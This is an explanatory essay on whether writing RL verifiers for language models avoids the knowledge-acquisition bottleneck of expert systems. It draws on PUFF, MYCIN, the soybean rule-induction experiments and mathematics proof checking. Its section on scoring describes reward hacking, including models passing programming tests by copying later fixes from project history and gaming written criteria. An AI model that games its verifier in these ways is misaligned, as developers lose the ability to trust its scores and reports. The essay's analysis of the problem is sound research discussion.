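# Is writing task verifiers easier than codifying expertise was for expert systems?

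## Stating a procedure and checking a result

An expert system is a computer program that reasons from if-then rules meant to capture what a human specialist knows. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s for work such as interpreting chemical measurements and diagnosing infections, and companies adopted them in the 1980s. The rules had to come from specialists, who often could not explain how they did their work. Getting their knowledge into a form a program could use was slow and costly, and researchers called this step the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

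Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get part of their skill from reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, an automatic procedure scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring procedure is called a verifier, or often a "grader". Some hold that RL avoids the obstacle that expert systems met, because a specialist only has to supply a way to tell good results from bad, not explain how to do the task. Others reply that where quality is a matter of judgement, the standards for scoring are as hard to put into words as the procedure was. A lot of money now depends on the answer. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 press report that the AI company Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in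 a year on RL environments, the settings in which models attempt such tasks.

### How specialists' knowledge became rules

PUFF, a small medical program, shows the older method at its best. Feigenbaum (1977) described it in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*. His group at Stanford built it with the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco to interpret lung tests. In these tests, a patient breathes into a tube, an instrument records volumes and flow rates, and a diagnostician decides whether the lungs are diseased, in what way and how badly. All of PUFF's knowledge about that decision was in 55 rules. One rule has four conditions: at least mild obstruction of the airways; at least a mild defect in the passage of gas into the blood; a total lung capacity of at least 110 percent of the predicted value; and a share of air left in the lungs after breathing out that exceeds the prediction by 10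 or more. If all four hold, there is "strongly suggestive" evidence, 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, that the obstruction is emphysema.

A separate program, the inference engine, applied the rules. The engineers took theirs from MYCIN, an earlier Stanford system for infectious diseases, by removing the rules about infections. The engine worked backwards from a possible diagnosis. To test for emphysema, it found the rules whose conclusion was emphysema, then checked each of their conditions against the patient's data or against further rules. The engine contained nothing about lungs, so the quality of the diagnosis depended almost wholly on the rules. Feigenbaum likewise concluded from a decade of such projects that performance came mainly from the specialist's knowledge and only secondarily from the inference method.

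Engineers worked out PUFF's 55 rules, which no medical textbook contained, by going through 100 cases with one lung physiologist. They chose the cases to span the range of disease. They added each new rule to the program, ran it on more cases, and showed the physiologist the results, including wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules so far. On 150 fresh cases, PUFF and the physician agreed roughly 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on whether a match had to be exact in severity or could be one degree off. All this took less than 50 hours of the expert's time.

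*Knowledge Engineering* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) describes how MYCIN's rules were written and tested. In one example, a user types in a rule saying that if an organism is a gram-negative rod, grows without oxygen, came from the blood and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably a bacteroides. The program prompts for a certainty from 1 to 10, the user types 9, and the program prints the rule back for approval. Entering the rule was easy, but testing and revising the rules was laborious. The expert told an engineer which rules to add or change. The engineer made the changes and reran old cases to see whether anything had broken, and the two discussed any problems. The expert then tried new cases until one failed, and the cycle began again. Buchanan and Shortliffe listed the time this took among the key problems of building an expert system.

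The builders thought the hardest part came even earlier, when an expert had to settle on concepts for describing the work. The words a specialist uses to explain a field to a novice were probably inadequate for solving problems at a high level. The builders had also wrongly assumed that an expert could write a new rule without looking at the others and could ignore how the program combined them. Some experts, unsure how much certainty to attach to a rule, wanted to see similar rules first so that they could place the new evidence between stronger and weaker evidence.

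Feigenbaum argued that much expert knowledge is private because the expert is "unable", rather than unwilling, to share it. Philosophers call such knowledge tacit, meaning that a person can do or judge something but cannot fully put it into words. Feigenbaum thought a second party could still uncover it by painstaking analysis, provided that the expert worked on many specific problems and did not simply lecture. PUFF supports him, at least for a narrow task whose inputs were mostly numbers. But uncovering the knowledge often took too much work. Tom Gruber, who studied this bottleneck for his doctorate, describes it on his website, in *Knowledge Acquisition*, as the main reason expert systems never became ubiquitous; businesses chose databases, which were far easier to build and maintain. Some researchers tried to avoid relying on the expert's account by deriving rules from examples of experts'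 decisions, as in a 1980 experiment on soybean diseases.

### How a score trains a language model

In the RL that AI companies now use, a task consists of a prompt and a verifier. The environment consists of the actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the files or simulated applications those actions affect. One of Barber and Denain's examples is a replica of a financial data terminal in which the model must find the five-year compound growth rates of some companies. The verifier checks whether the figures match the correct values.

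Suppose that a company's revenue rose from $100 million to $161 million in five years. The correct annual growth rate is the fifth root of 1.61, minus one, or 10.0 percent. The verifier is a programmatic check, a few lines of code that compare the model's figure with a stored 10.0 and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts. In three, it calculates the compound rate correctly and scores 1. In the other five, it divides the total growth of 61 percent by five, reports 12.2, and scores 0. GRPO, a common RL algorithm, compares attempts at the same task by subtracting the group's average score, here 0.375, from each score. The correct attempts get +0.625 and the others get −0.375. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the steps in the correct attempts become more probable and the steps in the wrong ones less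 so. After many rounds on many such tasks, the model routinely calculates growth rates with compounding.

No one wrote the formula down for the model. Someone had to work out the 10.0, so they either knew the procedure or trusted someone who did, but whoever knew it never had to explain it. Explaining the procedure is the work that the optimists think verifiers avoid.

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, the differences are zero, and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks on which a model already succeeds 2 or 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. RL can make a rare success common, but only if the success sometimes occurs. Those first successes depend on earlier training on a vast amount of human writing, which includes many explanations of compound growth, so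 when the scoring starts, the model has already learned some of what experts managed to state.

### The case for verifiers

The optimistic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts cannot say how they do their work.
2. Experts can tell whether the work was done well.
3. RL finds a way of doing the work from scores alone.
4. So nobody need state the procedure.

The best-known statement of the idea behind it is *Verifiability* (November 2025), by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founders. *Verifiability* argues that in the 1980s, when programmers wrote every program by hand, the best predictor of whether computers would change a job was specifiability. A job was specifiable if it consisted of transforming information by a routine that a programmer could easily spell out, as in typing or bookkeeping. Developers now specify an objective and let an optimisation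 procedure search for a neural network that does well on it, so Karpathy thinks the best predictor has become verifiability, by which he means the extent to which an AI can practise. Practice needs an environment that allows a fresh start after each attempt, makes many attempts practical, and rewards each attempt automatically.

Karpathy's examples from the 1980s are clerical jobs, and he does not discuss expert systems. Expert systems are a harder test of his contrast than bookkeeping is, because their builders tried to specify work that had no written routine. His claim that RL finds its own methods has some support from mathematics and programming. In a passage from his review of 2025, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), Karpathy observed that models trained on automatically checkable puzzles had developed ways of breaking problems into steps, which look like reasoning to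 a human. Mathematics and programming have clear answers, however, and Karpathy expected slower progress on creative and strategic work, where a model must rely on imitation or on whatever carries over from other training.

A few months earlier, in July 2025, Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, had put the point in bolder terms. Wei, also an AI researcher, began from the observation that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to verify. From this he drew his "verifier's law", according to which the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and everything both solvable and easy to verify will be solved. He named five conditions that make a task verifiable:

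- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking one solution takes seconds.
- Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
- Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

The "law" is a qualitative generalisation, since nobody has a scale for comparing verifiability with ease of training. Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and have so far been solved. But by his own account, a benchmark that fails the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular, so the sample leaves out most of the hard cases. He acknowledged that some tasks take as long to check as to do, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them, checking every statement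 in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet in a sentence that would take years to test.

Wei also pointed out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of test cases lets a programmer check code without reading it. This is the most useful part of his essay for a comparison with expert systems, because somebody has to write the key or the tests, and that person needs to know something about the subject. Even if the optimistic argument is right that nobody needs to state the procedure, the labour may shift to preparing the check.

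### Polanyi on the skill of judging

The claim that experts can tell good work from bad sounds safe. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher whose writings made tacit knowledge a standard topic, would have accepted it, but he denied that experts can say how they tell.

*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with bodily skills. A cyclist can keep a bicycle upright without being able to explain how, and even while holding a wrong theory of how it is done. Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. We attend to the whole performance (focal awareness), and we rely on many particulars, such as small muscular adjustments, without attending to them (subsidiary awareness). The two are mutually exclusive. A player who looks at the bat misses the ball, and someone who could concentrate entirely on the elements of a skill could not perform it.

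Polanyi then argued that recognition has the same structure. A doctor identifying a disease and a taxonomist classifying an insect both rely on clues they cannot fully list, and textbooks of symptoms are useless to a student who has not learned to apply them at the bedside. The police of his day had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the picture was only one clue among others. Polanyi called this recognition an intellectual skill, in which a pattern of finely graded features takes the place of coordinated muscles. His earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) covers connoisseurship, the trained ability to judge a thing, in its chapter on skills. In a sentence from the book included in the Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi’s Terminology*, he wrote that an apprentice who watches a master picks up rules that the master does not explicitly know.

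If Polanyi is right, experts rely on tacit skill both to carry out a procedure and to judge its result, so asking them for scoring criteria instead of a procedure may not help. For example, a wine taster who cannot explain how to make a great wine may find it just as hard to write down what makes one great.

This objection is serious, but its scope is limited. Polanyi's examples in the paper are mostly about identifying things, such as a face, a species or a disease, and he argues from similarities in structure without measuring how much of a judgement people can state. He also accepted that the tacit part can shrink, since motion studies identify some of the movements in a skill, and studying particulars and then recombining them can deepen understanding. He thought every such analysis was incomplete, but an incomplete list of criteria may still be good enough to train on. The objection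 also doesn't apply to the growth-rate task, where the check only compares two numbers. The two sides disagree about work that has no answer key, where the question is how much of the judgement an expert can write down and whether the rest matters.

### From recognising good work to scoring it

Anyone turning an expert's judgement into a verifier must be able to recognise a good result when shown one, state criteria in advance, make those criteria decidable by a program or a model judge (a language model that decides whether an answer meets a criterion), and keep the score valid while a model is trained to raise it. The premise that experts can tell whether work was done well covers only the first of these requirements.

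The experts who helped build expert systems could also recognise wrong results. The physiologist who worked on PUFF could see that a diagnosis was wrong, and MYCIN's experts tried cases until they found a failure. The bottleneck remained because somebody still had to convert each "that's wrong" into a better rule. In RL the weight update does the converting, which is a real advance, but it needs many verdicts. If a doctor needs five minutes to judge an attempt, one pass through 1,000 tasks with 64 attempts each would take over 5,300 hours, more than a hundred times the time PUFF's expert spent. The expert's judgement therefore has to exist in some form that can be applied without the expert.

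That form is usually written criteria, and Polanyi's objection applies strongly to these. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions to a programming task may pass the tests, but some are "nicer" and make better engineering trade-offs. An experienced programmer can see this by reading the code, but it is harder to say beforehand what will make an unseen solution nicer. Developers can avoid writing criteria by collecting experts' choices between outputs and using them to train a reward model, which learns to predict what people prefer. Like Polanyi's apprenticeship, this passes on some judgement that nobody could state. However, nobody can read the reasons for the model's scores, and the developer must still find out whether the scores stay accurate when another model trains against them.

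A criterion can also be easy to state but impossible for a machine to check. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly about Karpathy's essay gives an example. The software developer Tim Bray read an AI-generated biography of himself and found large errors, along with many subtle ones that only he would notice. "The facts must be right" is a clear standard, but a verifier would have to ask Bray to catch the subtle errors. The article welcomes Karpathy's emphasis on checking but warns that verification might prove harder than training the models. Professional criteria can pose the same difficulty. If a criterion requires medical advice to recommend urgent care "when appropriate", the person or program applying it must make the doctor's judgement about when urgent care is appropriate.

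Experts learn to judge from the work of colleagues and students who were mostly trying to do the job, so their judgment was not developed for RL, which favours anything that scores well. In some programming tasks, for example, a model can pass the tests by looking through the project's later history and copying the repair that human programmers eventually made. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score without achieving what the task was meant to achieve. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, one that takes many rounds of revision to reach. Models trained against written criteria have also found ways to reward hack. None of Wei's five conditions explicitly covers this problem. Low noise comes closest, but a check can track quality closely on the attempts a model makes before training and stop doing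 so afterwards because the attempts have changed.

All four requirements are easy to meet for the growth-rate task, so the optimistic argument holds almost unchanged. For a biography or medical advice, recognition may be the only requirement that is easy to meet.

### What to measure

The remaining work may or may not be lighter than writing rules was for expert systems, depending on the case. Four measures make the cases comparable.

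For PUFF, experts had to state 55 rules with thresholds and certainties. For a verifier, they may have to state one number, a set of tests or a page of weighted criteria (a rubric). The kind of statement matters as much as its length, because it is easier to give a correct answer than to set a standard for good advice.

Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a typical task at $200 to $2,000, which does not compare directly with PUFF's 50 hours of expert time. PUFF's rules applied to every patient who came through the laboratory, whereas a stored answer checks one question, and a developer may need thousands of them.

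The error rate counts two mistakes, accepting a bad result (a false pass) and rejecting a good one (a false fail). Even small error rates can do a lot of damage on hard tasks. Suppose a model truly succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts, and the verifier accepts all of those successes and 1 percent of the failures. Of 10,000 attempts, the verifier passes 200 correctly and 98 wrongly, so about a third of the attempts that training rewards are failures. For an expert system, the nearest equivalent is how often it disagrees with specialists on new cases, as in PUFF's trial on 150 patients. Both measures usually use another human judgement as the standard, and that judgement can be wrong.

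The last measure is behaviour under training, meaning whether the quality of the work keeps rising along with the score. Expert systems have no equivalent. A gap in PUFF's rules did harm when a patient's case happened to expose it, and the physiologist could then help fix it, but nothing in the system searched for gaps. A model in training makes thousands of attempts, and if any of them scores well because of a gap in the verifier, the next update makes that attempt more likely.

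## Soybean diagnosis by stated rules and by rules learned from examples

PUFF's engineers worked out their rules in conversation with a physiologist. A group at the University of Illinois compared two ways of producing rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. They wrote one set by formalizing what plant pathologists said about how they diagnose. A program derived the other set from a few hundred diagnoses that pathologists had made, a method known as rule induction. If experts show their judgement better than they describe it, the induced rules should perform better.

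Ryszard Michalski and R. L. Chilausky published the comparison in 1980, and it appeared again in 1999 as *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples*. Both rule sets went into PLANT/ds, an experimental advisory system. Michalski, Davis and colleagues described the system in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, published in *Plant Disease* in April 1983.

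### Two sets of rules for the same diseases

PLANT/ds covered 17 diseases common in Illinois. Before anyone could write a rule or learn one from examples, the team had to decide how to describe a plant. They chose 41 descriptors, such as the month, the rainfall, the condition of the stem and the kind of leaf spots, and listed the values each could take. They wanted descriptors that a grower could supply without a microscope, and they distinguished between two values only if the difference might change a diagnosis.

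The induction program belonged to the AQ family of programs, which Michalski had developed since 1969. It takes a set of cases, each with descriptor values and the pathologist's diagnosis. For each disease, the program searches for combinations of conditions that cover all the cases of that disease and no cases of other diseases. Many combinations usually qualify, and the program chooses among them using a preference that the user sets.

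The induced rule for purple seed stain has two alternatives, and a plant needs to match only one. The longer alternative has eight conditions, including purple discolouration of the seeds. The shorter has three: normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size. A pathologist would be unlikely to omit the purple discolouration, but the shorter version works as long as no other disease in the collection shows the same three signs.

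The pathologists' own descriptions needed a richer format. Some symptoms mattered only at certain times of year, and the pathologists treated some symptoms as crucial and others as merely confirming a diagnosis. The team therefore split each stated rule into a significant part and a confirmatory part, and assumed that the first should carry 80 percent of the weight and the second 20 percent.

Suppose a grower reports a problem across whole fields in August. Rainfall, temperature and stems are normal. The leaves are abnormal, with mildew on the upper surface and spots without yellow halos, and some have fallen early. The stated rule for powdery mildew has three significant conditions (August or September, abnormal leaves, mildew on the upper leaf surface). All three hold, so their average is 1. The rule also has two confirmatory conditions, below-normal rainfall and a temperature at or above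 normal. Only the second holds, so their average is 0.5. The score for powdery mildew is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

The rule for downy mildew is longer. Its significant conditions include the time of year, rainfall at or above normal, damage to whole fields and leaf spots without yellow halos, all of which hold. It also requires mildew on the lower leaf surface, which fails. A further condition requires abnormal, mouldy seeds if the month is September or October, and in August the program counts it as met. Michalski and colleagues averaged six 1s and a 0 to get 0.86. Early leaf fall confirms the diagnosis and the absence of malformed leaves does not, so the confirmatory part again averages 0.5, and the total is 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.79. (The printed rule has eight significant conditions, not seven. Counting them all would raise the total to 0.80 and leave the diagnosis unchanged.)

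PLANT/ds discards any disease that scores below 0.65 on the stated rules, puts the highest scorer first and lists others within 0.2 of it as alternatives. The grower would therefore see powdery mildew first and downy mildew as an alternative. If the mildew were on the lower surface instead, powdery mildew would fall to 0.64 and be discarded, while downy mildew would rise to 0.9. The team found by experiment both the 0.65 threshold and the best way of combining the scores, so even the stated rules depended on numbers that were not in anybody's account of how to diagnose a plant.

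### The test on 340 cases

The team ran both rule sets on 340 cases with known diagnoses.

| | Stated rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis among those listed | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis given | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diagnoses listed | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The stated rules failed to put the right disease first for about 96 plants, and the induced rules for about 8. The gap nearly disappears if a diagnosis counts as correct whenever the right disease is anywhere on the list. This test is easier, since the list had almost three entries on average, but the result suggests that the pathologists had mostly named the right symptoms and that the stated rules did badly at weighing one disease against another. MYCIN's experts had similar difficulty attaching a certainty to a rule.

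Some of the gap may also have come from comparing a first draft of the expert's rules with a finished set of induced rules. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985), the AI researcher Donald Michie gave the results of an earlier version, from 1976, which had 19 diseases, 35 descriptors, 307 cases to learn from and 376 new cases for the test. Rules obtained by interviewing Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist who specialised in soybeans, were 83 percent accurate. The induced rules misclassified one plant. After seeing this, Jacobsen improved his rules to 93 percent with the computer's help, which closed more than half of the gap. He then replaced his own rules with the program's as his reference material.

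PUFF's rules had gone through the same kind of revision, case by case, before their final trial. Comparing induced rules with stated rules that an expert has already corrected is probably fairer. On Michie's figures, the induced rules still do better in that comparison, but by 6 or 7 points instead of 16.

Results from medicine were less dramatic. *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15* (Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues, 1986) reports tests of a later AQ program on patient records from Ljubljana. In each of four runs per problem, the program learned from 70 percent of the cases and was tested on the rest. In predicting whether breast cancer would return within five years, the rules were right in 66 to 68 percent of cases, depending on how much they were pruned, and five specialists averaged 64 percent. In identifying where in the body a cancer had started, with 22 possible locations,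 the unpruned rules reached 39 percent and four oncologists 42 percent. The induced rules thus did about as well as the specialists themselves. Induction showed a large gain only in the soybean test, which compared it with the rules experts had stated rather than with the decisions they made.

The two cancer problems also had incomplete attributes, the term these researchers used for descriptors. The recorded facts were not enough to separate patients with different outcomes, even when searched in combination.

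### Errors in the records and in the rules

The soybean data later went into a public collection of machine learning datasets at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, tried to reproduce the 1980 results and could not. *Soybean data explanation* (1992) consists of her letters and notes, which Eric Bloedorn forwarded to the collection's keepers. She reported that the 1980 study covered 15 diseases and 35 attributes, with 290 training cases and 340 test cases. The 1983 article also gives 340 test cases, so the table above probably repeats the 1980 test.

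Edwards found 144 cases with a contradiction: the plant was recorded as having a normal stem and as having fallen over because of its stem ("lodging"). In 39 cases, some of them among the 144, a colour was recorded for stem cankers although the plant had none. She thought somebody had swapped "yes" and "no" for lodging when coding the file. Inverting the values left only four contradictions between stem and lodging. Correcting the contradictions made little difference overall. In her analysis of the stated rules, it raised the average share of cases identified from 82.9 to 83.0 percent.

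Two of the stated rules worried Edwards more. The rule for rhizoctonia root rot required below-normal rainfall, but all ten cases of the disease in the UCI file had above-normal rainfall. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the stated rule required normal or higher rainfall and the induced rule required normal or lower. The ten UCI cases of this disease agreed with the induced rule, but all 17 cases in a second file, which Michalski's group sent her, agreed with the stated rule. She could not determine which was right.

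The phyllosticta conflict shows a weakness in the test. An induced rule picks up whatever the collected cases have in common, including a coding error or the weather of one season. This raises its score when the test cases share the same peculiarity, but it doesn't help a rule that a pathologist wrote from years of experience. The 97.6 percent is therefore a good measure of how the induced rules would do on more records of the same kind, but a less certain guide to how they would do on a farm in another year. Information from a farm would also be incomplete, and *PLANT/ds Revisited* (Uhrik, 1982) reports that both rule sets handled incomplete information badly.

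None of this is likely to explain a 26-point gap. But Edwards failed to reproduce the results, even for simple rules such as the one for brown stem rot, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

### From soybeans to a product

Michie thought the soybean result pointed to a way around the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. He observed that a master trains an apprentice mostly by presenting a well-chosen series of examples, not by reciting the rules of the craft. Tests at his Edinburgh laboratory had also convinced him that the more complex a skill is, the less of it an expert can put into words. If so, the kind of patient interviewing that produced PUFF would fail on the skills most worth capturing.

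Michie's laboratory built on ID3, an induction program by Ross Quinlan. Quinlan wrote the first version in 1978 as an exercise for a course Michie was teaching at Stanford, extending a 1960s algorithm by the psychologist Earl Hunt. ID3 produces a decision tree, a branching series of questions about a case. It picks the attribute that best separates the classes, divides the examples by their value for that attribute, and repeats this within each group until every group contains a single class. The laboratory improved its handling of numbers, and a company sold the result for the IBM Personal Computer as Expert-Ease. A user typed in up to about 300 examples with at most 31 attributes each, and the program returned a tree.

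Michie accepted that somebody had to say which attributes to record, and he knew of no source for them except the specialist. He did not think this was a problem because, in his experience, specialists had no trouble naming the relevant measurements, and if they named too many, the program ignored the useless ones.

### Bloomfield's objections

Brian Bloomfield, of the Open University, thought that learning rules from examples only moved the difficulty from stating the rules to choosing the examples. *Capturing expertise by rule induction* (*The Knowledge Engineering Review*, 1987) used Expert-Ease as its case study. His main argument was that a training set is more than a list of decisions, because someone has to choose examples that together cover the expertise. He thought it unclear why experts who cannot explain the basis of their expertise should be able to tell which examples would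 convey it.

Bloomfield regarded the attributes as perhaps the most important input and made the same point about them. Experts can name features they consider relevant, but they can't know that the list is sufficient. The program cannot determine this either, and the features they include may lead it to false rules. Bloomfield borrowed an example from a critic named Fox, in which every patient in a set of records has a different age. Age then separates the examples perfectly, even if it has nothing to do with the disease. An expert would notice that age was a spurious clue, but might miss a more plausible one. Even an expert who is sure that a factor matters may not know how to divide it into values.

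To show what it means for a program to classify its examples, Bloomfield gave Expert-Ease ten points on a plane. Each had an X value, a Y value and a class, which was "yes" if the point lay on the line Y = X and "no" otherwise:

- Yes: (1, 1), (3, 3), (6, 6), (10, 10)
- No: (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1), (5, 1), (6, 7), (8, 9)

A person soon sees that the answer is "yes" when the two numbers are equal. Expert-Ease could not find this rule, because each question in its trees compares one attribute with a fixed value, so it can never compare X with Y. It divided the plane into blocks of "yes" and blocks of "no" instead. A tree of this type might work as follows:

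- If Y is below 2, only the point (1, 1) is a "yes".
- If Y is from 2 to 6, the point is a "yes".
- If Y is from 7 to 9, the point is a "no".
- If Y is 10 or more, the point is a "yes".

This tree sorts all ten points correctly, but it accepts (3, 5), which is off the line, and rejects (8, 8), which is on it. More examples would make the blocks smaller and the errors rarer, but the program would still not have the rule. Bloomfield added that a single extra example could sometimes produce a quite different-looking tree, with questions about attributes the old tree did not use.

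He still proposed using induction where experts can be confident of supplying all the important examples, the attributes are clearly defined, guidelines exist for odd cases, and someone has considered the consequences of a wrong classification. He also wanted deeper reasons for believing a rule than its plausibility to an expert, who might never have used it in practice.

Bratko and Michie (1987), in *Some comments on rule induction*, replied that the ability of experts to supply good examples was "a regular empirical finding", and cited the 1976 soybean result. They pointed out that every method of capturing knowledge fails if the attributes are inadequate, and thought induction helped by revealing where an attribute is missing and discarding those that do not matter. For the line Y = X, they argued that a rule is limited by the language available for describing the cases, and that an attribute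 that is true when X equals Y would solve the problem. They added that in their own practice induction had often been faster and more accurate than interviews. Michie declared that he was a director of the company that sold Expert-Ease.

The reply about the line is correct, but only someone who already knows the rule would think of adding that attribute. Bloomfield's answer, *More comments on rule induction*, made a similar point about missing attributes. Expert-Ease reveals a missing attribute when two examples have identical values but different classes. The expert can then add any attribute that distinguishes the two, but deciding whether it is the right one takes the kind of slow reflection that induction was supposed to make unnecessary. Bloomfield also knew of a chess endgame expert who had found supplying examples "traumatic".

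Bloomfield's evidence was a toy problem and an anecdote, so he did not show that induction often fails in practice. Bratko and Michie's evidence was the soybean experiment, where plain observations such as rainfall and leaf spots were enough and nobody had to guess the answer in advance. Testing on fresh cases also addresses part of Bloomfield's worry, since an inadequate list of attributes will usually lead to low accuracy, as it did with the cancer records. But such a test would not catch a spurious clue that the fresh cases happen to share.

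Later work partly supported both sides. Webb and Wells, in *Recent progress in machine-expert collaboration for knowledge acquisition*, agreed in the mid-1990s that experts are good at handling examples and often struggle to explain how a rule should change. They also described a case in which either of two attributes separates the examples equally well, so the program has to choose arbitrarily, while an expert may know that only one choice makes sense. Their solution was to show the expert the alternative rules and let them pick one or give a counterexample to a rule that looked wrong.

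### From labelled plants to verifiers

According to the 1986 paper on AQ15, experts are known to be better at giving examples and counterexamples than at formalising their knowledge as rules. The soybean experiment is good evidence for this when the task is to sort cases into a fixed set of classes. It supports the optimists' view of verifiers because it shows that a developer can sometimes use an expert's judgement without first getting the expert to explain it.

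The labelled plants would serve as a verifier even without any induced rules. If a developer were training a language model to diagnose soybean diseases, the model would read a description of a plant and name a disease, and a program would compare its answer with the pathologist's. The pathologist would have to state one diagnosis per plant. Preparing the cases would still take a lot of work, since the 290 training cases of the 1980 study, with 35 attributes each, required more than 10,000 recorded values. Mistakes in the diagnoses would also cause the program to pass wrong answers and fail correct ones.

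The labels can come from recorded outcomes instead of an expert. Michie described a student at Illinois, Helmut Braun, who used induction to predict the Dow Jones stock index over the next fourteen days. Braun induced one set of rules from a professional forecaster's past predictions and another from the record of what the index then did. Michie expected the actual outcomes to give the better rules, since a program that learns only from a forecaster's predictions also learns the forecaster's mistakes. A verifier that checks results against actual outcomes has the same advantage when those outcomes are known in time.

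All of these labels are for cases that somebody has already examined or that events have already decided. With 17 possible diseases, one diagnosis is enough to mark every answer a model could give about that plant. If the task were to advise the grower on dealing with the disease, the possible answers would be endless, and judging one would not settle how to judge the next. The expert would have to write criteria for advice nobody has seen yet, or the developer would have to train a reward model on the expert's past verdicts, which is the modern form of learning from decisions. Bloomfield expected trouble with what both approaches require, which is working on examples the expert did not have in mind.

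Soybean plants also do not adapt to the rules that classify them. The short rule for purple seed stain could leave out the colour purple because real plants with normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size happened to have that disease. If a developer used the same rule to score a model's attempts to describe the disease realistically, it could be a poor verifier even if it classified every plant in the collection correctly. It would give full marks to a description with normal leaves and green, shrivelled seeds of normal size, so training would favour that description.

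## Answer keys and proof checking in mathematics

Mathematics suits verifiers even better than soybean diagnosis does, because a result is either right or wrong and mathematicians rarely disagree for long about which. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, gives this as a practical reason for testing models on mathematics. The subject also comes close to meeting all five of Wei's conditions. Developers can compare a model's final answer with a stored one. They can also have the model write its proof in a formal language and use a program called a proof assistant to check every step.

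### One problem and two ways to check it

A problem adapted from an American school competition asks for a proof that ((n+2)! − (n+1)!)/n! is a perfect square for every whole number n from 9 upwards. (n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so 4! is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24.) For n = 9 the expression equals 100, or 10 squared.

To check answers, a developer would ask for the value at one n, such as 9, and compare the model's answer with the stored value, 100. The comparison would work equally well whether the model multiplied out the huge products or found a shortcut.

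In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, both the statement and the proof must be written as code. A proof is a series of commands called tactics, each of which turns the current goal into simpler ones until nothing is left to prove. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* includes a proof, found by an early language-model prover, that ((n+2)! − (n+1)!)/n! is the square of some whole number x. The first tactic, `use n + 1`, sets x to n + 1. The next clears the fraction, and the last confirms by algebra that the two sides are equal. A reader can do the same by hand. Dividing by n! leaves (n+2)(n+1) − (n+1), which factors into (n+1)(n+1).

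The clever part is thinking of n + 1. A mathematician might arrive at it by trying small cases or by noticing the common factor, but nobody had to explain either method to the prover, and Lean would also have accepted n + 1 from a lucky guess. OpenAI's researchers collected statements of increasing difficulty without supplying proofs. Each proof the prover found became training data, and after eight rounds it could solve 41.2 percent of a standard set of competition problems, compared with a previous best of 29.3 percent.

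This is what the optimists predict, and answer matching has worked on a much larger scale. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL that rewards correct final answers took language models from poor results to near-perfect ones on two leading American mathematics competitions within a year.

Lean does rely on expertise that somebody had to state, but that expertise is about what makes a proof valid, not how to find one. Logicians specified which steps are legitimate, and mathematicians wrote formal definitions of the objects they study. Once written, those rules and definitions can be reused for every theorem that involves them, much as PUFF's rules were reused for every patient.

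### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Suppose the developer asks instead whether the expression is always a perfect square, and stores "yes" as the answer. A model computes 100 for n = 9 and 121 for n = 10, both squares, and answers yes. The answer is correct, but two cases don't prove that it holds for every n. The same method would lead the model to answer that n² + n + 41 is always prime. That expression is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 41².

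The pass is correct if the developer cares only about the answer. If the developer wants a model that reasons soundly, it is a false pass, and training on it makes unsound reasoning more likely. Shao and colleagues observed that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and are poor judges of proofs, often accepting ones with obvious flaws. Many problems also have no final answer to compare, because the task is to prove a given statement.

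### Errors in FrontierMath's answers

A stored answer has to be right, which is hard to guarantee when only a few specialists can solve the problem. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred problems that Epoch AI maintains for testing models. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them, and a typical one takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but wanted a thorough human review before publishing new scores.

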